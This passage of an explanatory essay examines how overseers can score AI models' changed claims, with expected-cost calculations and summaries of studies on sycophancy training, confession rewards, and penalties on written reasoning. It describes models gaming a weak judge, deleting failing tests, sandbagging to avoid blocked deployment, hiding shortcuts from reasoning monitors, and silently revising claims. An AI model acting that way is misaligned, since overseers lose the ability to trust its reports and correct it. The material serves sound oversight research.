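The protocol needs a claim that is definitely true or false, and a check that a false claim has a known chance of failing. This excludes creative work, personal preferences, contested judgements such as whether a policy is fair, and claims whose evidence the overseer can't obtain. Questioning can still be useful in these cases, but it can't provide a guarantee, however many answers are satisfactory.

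Even a factual claim can be unsuitable. "The change eliminates the memory leak" covers every sequence of requests the server might receive. The leak might appear only after a rare sequence, so the engineer can't say how likely a random test is to expose it.

The engineer could ask the model to commit to a narrower claim, such as that memory use stays flat in each of 500 recorded hours of traffic. Software could check every one of those hours. But this is a different claim, so the model should openly withdraw or qualify the original one. She would also have to decide whether the recordings are similar enough to future traffic to justify a release.

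## Rewarding open correction and penalising hidden revision

An overseer who finds that a model has changed a claim first asks which version still stands. Developers can also use these findings to train models, and the score they give one change affects how a model handles the next. The engineer wants the model to respond to the failed load test with "I withdraw that claim", but a badly chosen score can reward it more for replying "as I stated".

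### Four scoring rules

The table applies four simple rules to three replies from the memory-leak dialogue and its variants.

| Rule | "As I stated, the change reduces the leak", after the failed test | "I withdraw that claim", after the failed test | "Sorry, you're right", after a bare "are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise every change | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
| Penalise only unannounced changes | Penalty | No penalty | No penalty |
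| Reward justified corrections | No reward | Reward | No reward |
| Score only the final answer | Good score if the leak did shrink | No answer to score | Bad score if the first answer was right |

Penalising every change is the easiest rule to apply, because the overseer only has to compare two claims. But under this rule, a model that has said "eliminates the leak" does best by defending the claim even when its own test contradicts it. Krabbe rejected a ban on retraction because it encourages this kind of stubbornness. The rule also encourages vagueness, since a model that says "this should help with memory" will never have to change its answer.

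If only unannounced changes carry a penalty, the model no longer has an incentive to defend a refuted claim. But it can also open with the boldest claim available and retract it without penalty if anybody checks. Users who don't check are left with the bold claim. The rule also doesn't discourage sycophancy, because a model that openly abandons a correct claim under pressure scores as well as one that openly corrects an error.

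Rewarding justified corrections separates those two cases, but someone has to judge the justification, and a careless version of the rule gives models an incentive to make mistakes. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) train models to write an answer, then a critique, then a marked revision if the critique finds an error. Fixing a wrong answer earns the highest revision score, followed by replacing one wrong answer with another, needlessly revising a right answer, and turning a right answer into a wrong one. Leaving the answer unchanged scores zero.

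The stage that trains revision adds this score to a reward for the final answer, so a model that answers wrongly and then corrects itself earns more than one that is right from the start. An earlier stage rewards accurate first answers, and keeping a large enough reward for them throughout training would remove the problem. The formula also gives the top score to a lucky switch, because it measures whether the new answer is correct, not what supported the change.

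Scoring only the final answer gives the model no reason to mention a revision. Han and colleagues object that it also gives little guidance on whether a revision was worth making. In the long reasoning they examined, over 90 percent of revisions did not change whether the answer was correct. Overseers face a further problem, since someone may already have acted on the earlier answer.

### When hiding a change is cheaper

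A simple calculation shows how these rules can go wrong. Its numbers are illustrative. Suppose a model has made a claim that turns out to be false. Withdrawing it openly costs *r*. If the model revises it silently, the overseer catches the revision with probability *d* and imposes a penalty *p*, so the average cost is *d* × *p*. Hiding is cheaper whenever

*d* × *p* < *r*

With *r* = 1 and *d* = 0.6, the penalty for hidden revision, *p*, must exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67, before open retraction carries the lower expected penalty. A rule that penalises every change equally sets *p* equal to *r*, so hiding a change always carries the lower expected penalty if the overseer sees every announced change but misses some silent ones.

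The model can avoid both costs by never saying anything definite. A vague answer has its own cost, *v*, because users find it less helpful. To compare the two, suppose that 30 percent of the model's specific claims turn out to be false. Suppose also that the overseer wrongly reports a hidden revision for 8 percent of the true claims, which is how often GPT-5 as a direct judge flagged consistent dialogues in Lewis and colleagues' test. The average cost of a specific claim is then

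0.3 × (the smaller of *r* and *d* × *p*) + 0.7 × 0.08 × *p*

| Cost of open retraction (*r*) | Penalty for hidden revision (*p*) | Cheaper response to an error | Average cost of a specific claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Hide it | 0.24 |
| 1 | 2 | Retract openly | 0.41 |
| 1 | 10 | Retract openly | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Retract openly | 0.09 |

If a vague answer incurs a loss of 0.5, the model should make specific claims in every row except the third. Raising the penalty from 2 to 10 doesn't strengthen the incentive to retract openly in this example, because open retraction already led to the smaller loss. It only increases the loss from false accusations, which pushes the model towards vagueness.

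Reducing the penalty for open retraction, *r*, works better than raising the penalty for equivocation. This matters most for shifts that are hard to detect. If an overseer catches only one equivocation in ten, the penalty for equivocation must exceed 10 when *r* is 1, but only 2 when *r* is 0.2.

If retraction carries no penalty, the model needs another reason to be careful. The overseer could penalise the original error, whether or not the model later corrects it. This doesn't affect the choice between hiding an error and retracting it, provided that the overseer can find errors independently. If the overseer learns about an error only from the retraction, the penalty becomes part of *r* again.

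### What happens in training

Models don't perform this calculation, but training can push them towards whichever behaviour is rewarded more. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested a similar threshold by asking small models whether computer programs were correct. A test can confirm that a program is buggy if the model supplies an input on which it fails, but no test can confirm that a program is correct. The models therefore received a fixed reward for answering "correct", even when the program had a bug, and a larger reward for answering "buggy" with an input that made the program fail.

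The baseline prediction was that a model would stay honest about buggy programs if the larger reward times the model's chance of finding a working input exceeded the fixed reward. The researchers tested this on programs, logic problems and school mathematics, in seven conditions. No run above this threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. In some runs slightly below it, the models also stayed honest because their evidence improved during training.

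Setting the reward for the honest verdict too high caused a different problem. When the expected reward for that verdict was twice the fixed reward, two code models recognised 79 and 78 percent of correct programs, about as many as before training. At three times the fixed reward, they recognised only 45 and 52 percent and labelled the rest buggy. A large reward for corrections could similarly teach a model to withdraw sound claims.

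The mathematics condition supports the concern about vagueness. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost points. The model was right about 70 percent of the time when it answered, so guessing should score worse on average than "I don't know" once the penalty exceeds about 2.3. By the paper's formula, the model kept answering at a penalty of about 3 but had almost stopped at about 9. Giving no answer is an extreme form of vagueness, and a model that can give a half-answer might start doing so at a lower penalty.

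One remedy is to score precision directly. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) trains agents to write down what they believe before each action, and one version of its reward also scores that statement. This reward scores an exact statement of what the evidence leaves open higher than a broader one or a guess, and it penalises a statement that is too narrow far more than one that is too wide. This ordering is sensible for claims, but applying it relies on a simulator that provides the exact belief the agent should hold. An overseer of an ordinary conversation would have to estimate that belief.

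### Training for justified changes

A developer also has to train the model to distinguish good reasons for changing a claim from bad ones. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, generated practice conversations by having two small models discuss trivia questions. At each turn, the models wrote several replies, some persuasive, some accepting and some resistant. The researchers scored each reply by whether it was correct and how many correct answers followed from it. They then trained larger and smaller models to prefer the higher-scoring replies.

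One version of the training used only examples of resisting a wrong answer, another used only examples of accepting a right one, and the balanced version used equal numbers of both. The test also had equal numbers of both cases. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Training | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
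| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the model only to resist made it stubborn, as expected from a rule against every change. It also didn't help the model keep its correct answers on this test, although results varied widely between runs and some runs produced models that refused to answer. In a separate test that challenged answers with "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1 to 40.1 percent, while the balanced model's stayed at about 73 percent.

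The balanced training seems to have taught models to compare the plausibility of the two answers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96 percent accuracy whether the 8B model would switch, based on the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and the alternative. How confident either speaker sounded made no significant difference. Comparing plausibility is a good defence against pressure without evidence, but it could fail when sound evidence supports an answer the model considers unlikely.

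In a more recent study with less encouraging results, Ma and colleagues trained four small models on examples of resisting pressure, examples of updating on evidence, or both. On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure reduced how often it yielded without evidence by 32.9 percentage points. But it also corrected its errors less often, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 points when the user presented it as an opinion.

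Training on both kinds of example helped, but it didn't improve both abilities in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Ma and colleagues found that the two kinds of answer change depend on many of the same parts of the model, so suppressing one tends to weaken the other. Stengel-Eskin's team did better, perhaps partly because their test closely resembled the training conversations. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, because their method also greatly improved Llama 3.1 8B.

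A developer should measure both abilities after any training against sycophancy. Neither study measured whether models acknowledged changing their answers, so a model could pass both tests even if it moved to the right answer after good evidence and introduced it with "as I stated".

### Rewarding a separate confession

A developer can also reward a model for admitting a fault without changing the score for the fault itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way. After the main answer, a system message prompts the model to report which instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores this confession for honesty. The score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a violation.

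Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4 percent. As described, this is a share of all answers, including those that followed the instructions, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. According to OpenAI, almost all these failures to confess happened because the model was confused, for example because it hadn't noticed its mistake.

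In one experiment, the same weak judge scored a model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. Its confessions still became more accurate during training, and eventually they disclosed nearly every failure.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, use expected reward to explain why a model that cheats on a task may still confess honestly. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader, so cheating has the higher expected reward. The model might also have a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader in its confession, but it can easily show how it cheated. If an honest confession convinces the grader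 more than half the time, honesty has the higher expected reward in the confession.

Their follow-up compared confessions before and after training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but made it more likely to state when its misbehaviour had caused it to fail an objective. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). In most apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to avoid a score that would block its deployment.

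A confession prompt could ask the model to list every claim it had changed, quote both versions, and state whether it had announced the change. The overseer should be able to verify an honest report easily by checking the quotations against the transcript. Barak and colleagues warn that a model might answer such questions honestly but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about. The prompt would therefore also need to ask about changes in meaning and in standards of proof. Even then, a model couldn't report an equivocation it hadn't noticed.

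If silent revision improves the main answer's score, confessions also leave that incentive in place. The overseer can use confessions to learn where silent revisions happen and improve the detector. But if the overseer penalises an answer for a revision admitted in its confession, admitting the change will again lower the model's reward.

The confession and the main answer also share weights, so training one could affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights that are switched off while the main model answers. Training the reporter then can't alter the main model's behaviour.

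### When a penalty falls on the admission

Penalising an admission can teach a model to stop making it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn the reward without properly doing the task) to a model's written reasoning. The results come from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. They appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

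During the run, terms related to shortcuts appeared 61 percent less often in the model's reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts.

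The same thing could happen with changed claims if the overseer finds them mainly by looking for phrases like "I was wrong" or "I withdraw". The penalty would then fall almost entirely on models that announce their changes. The overseer should instead find changes by comparing the two claims, and penalise only those that the model didn't clearly announce.

The comparison has other limits. A shortcut is a fault whether or not the model mentions it, so Google couldn't solve the problem by rewarding admitted shortcuts. Changing a claim is often the right thing to do, so a developer can leave open correction unpenalised or even reward it. A silent revision leaves both versions of the claim in the transcript, where an overseer can compare them without relying on the model's reasoning, although this works less well for equivocation. Google's percentages come from one small run about shortcuts,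 so they don't predict how many models would hide changed claims under a similar penalty.

Penalties can reduce bad behaviour when they target the behaviour itself. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognise cheating from a model's internal activity while it wrote code. The model's instructions encouraged cheating, such as deleting a test that the code failed. Strong penalties based on the detector reduced the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91 percent to 1–5 percent. The detector remained accurate as the model changed, and the model could still produce honest, correct solutions.

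Jiang and colleagues also trained the detector on failed attempts to cheat, because training should discourage a model from deleting one test even if it fails another. By the same reasoning, "as I stated, the change reduces the leak" should count as a hidden revision even if the engineer notices the difference at once.
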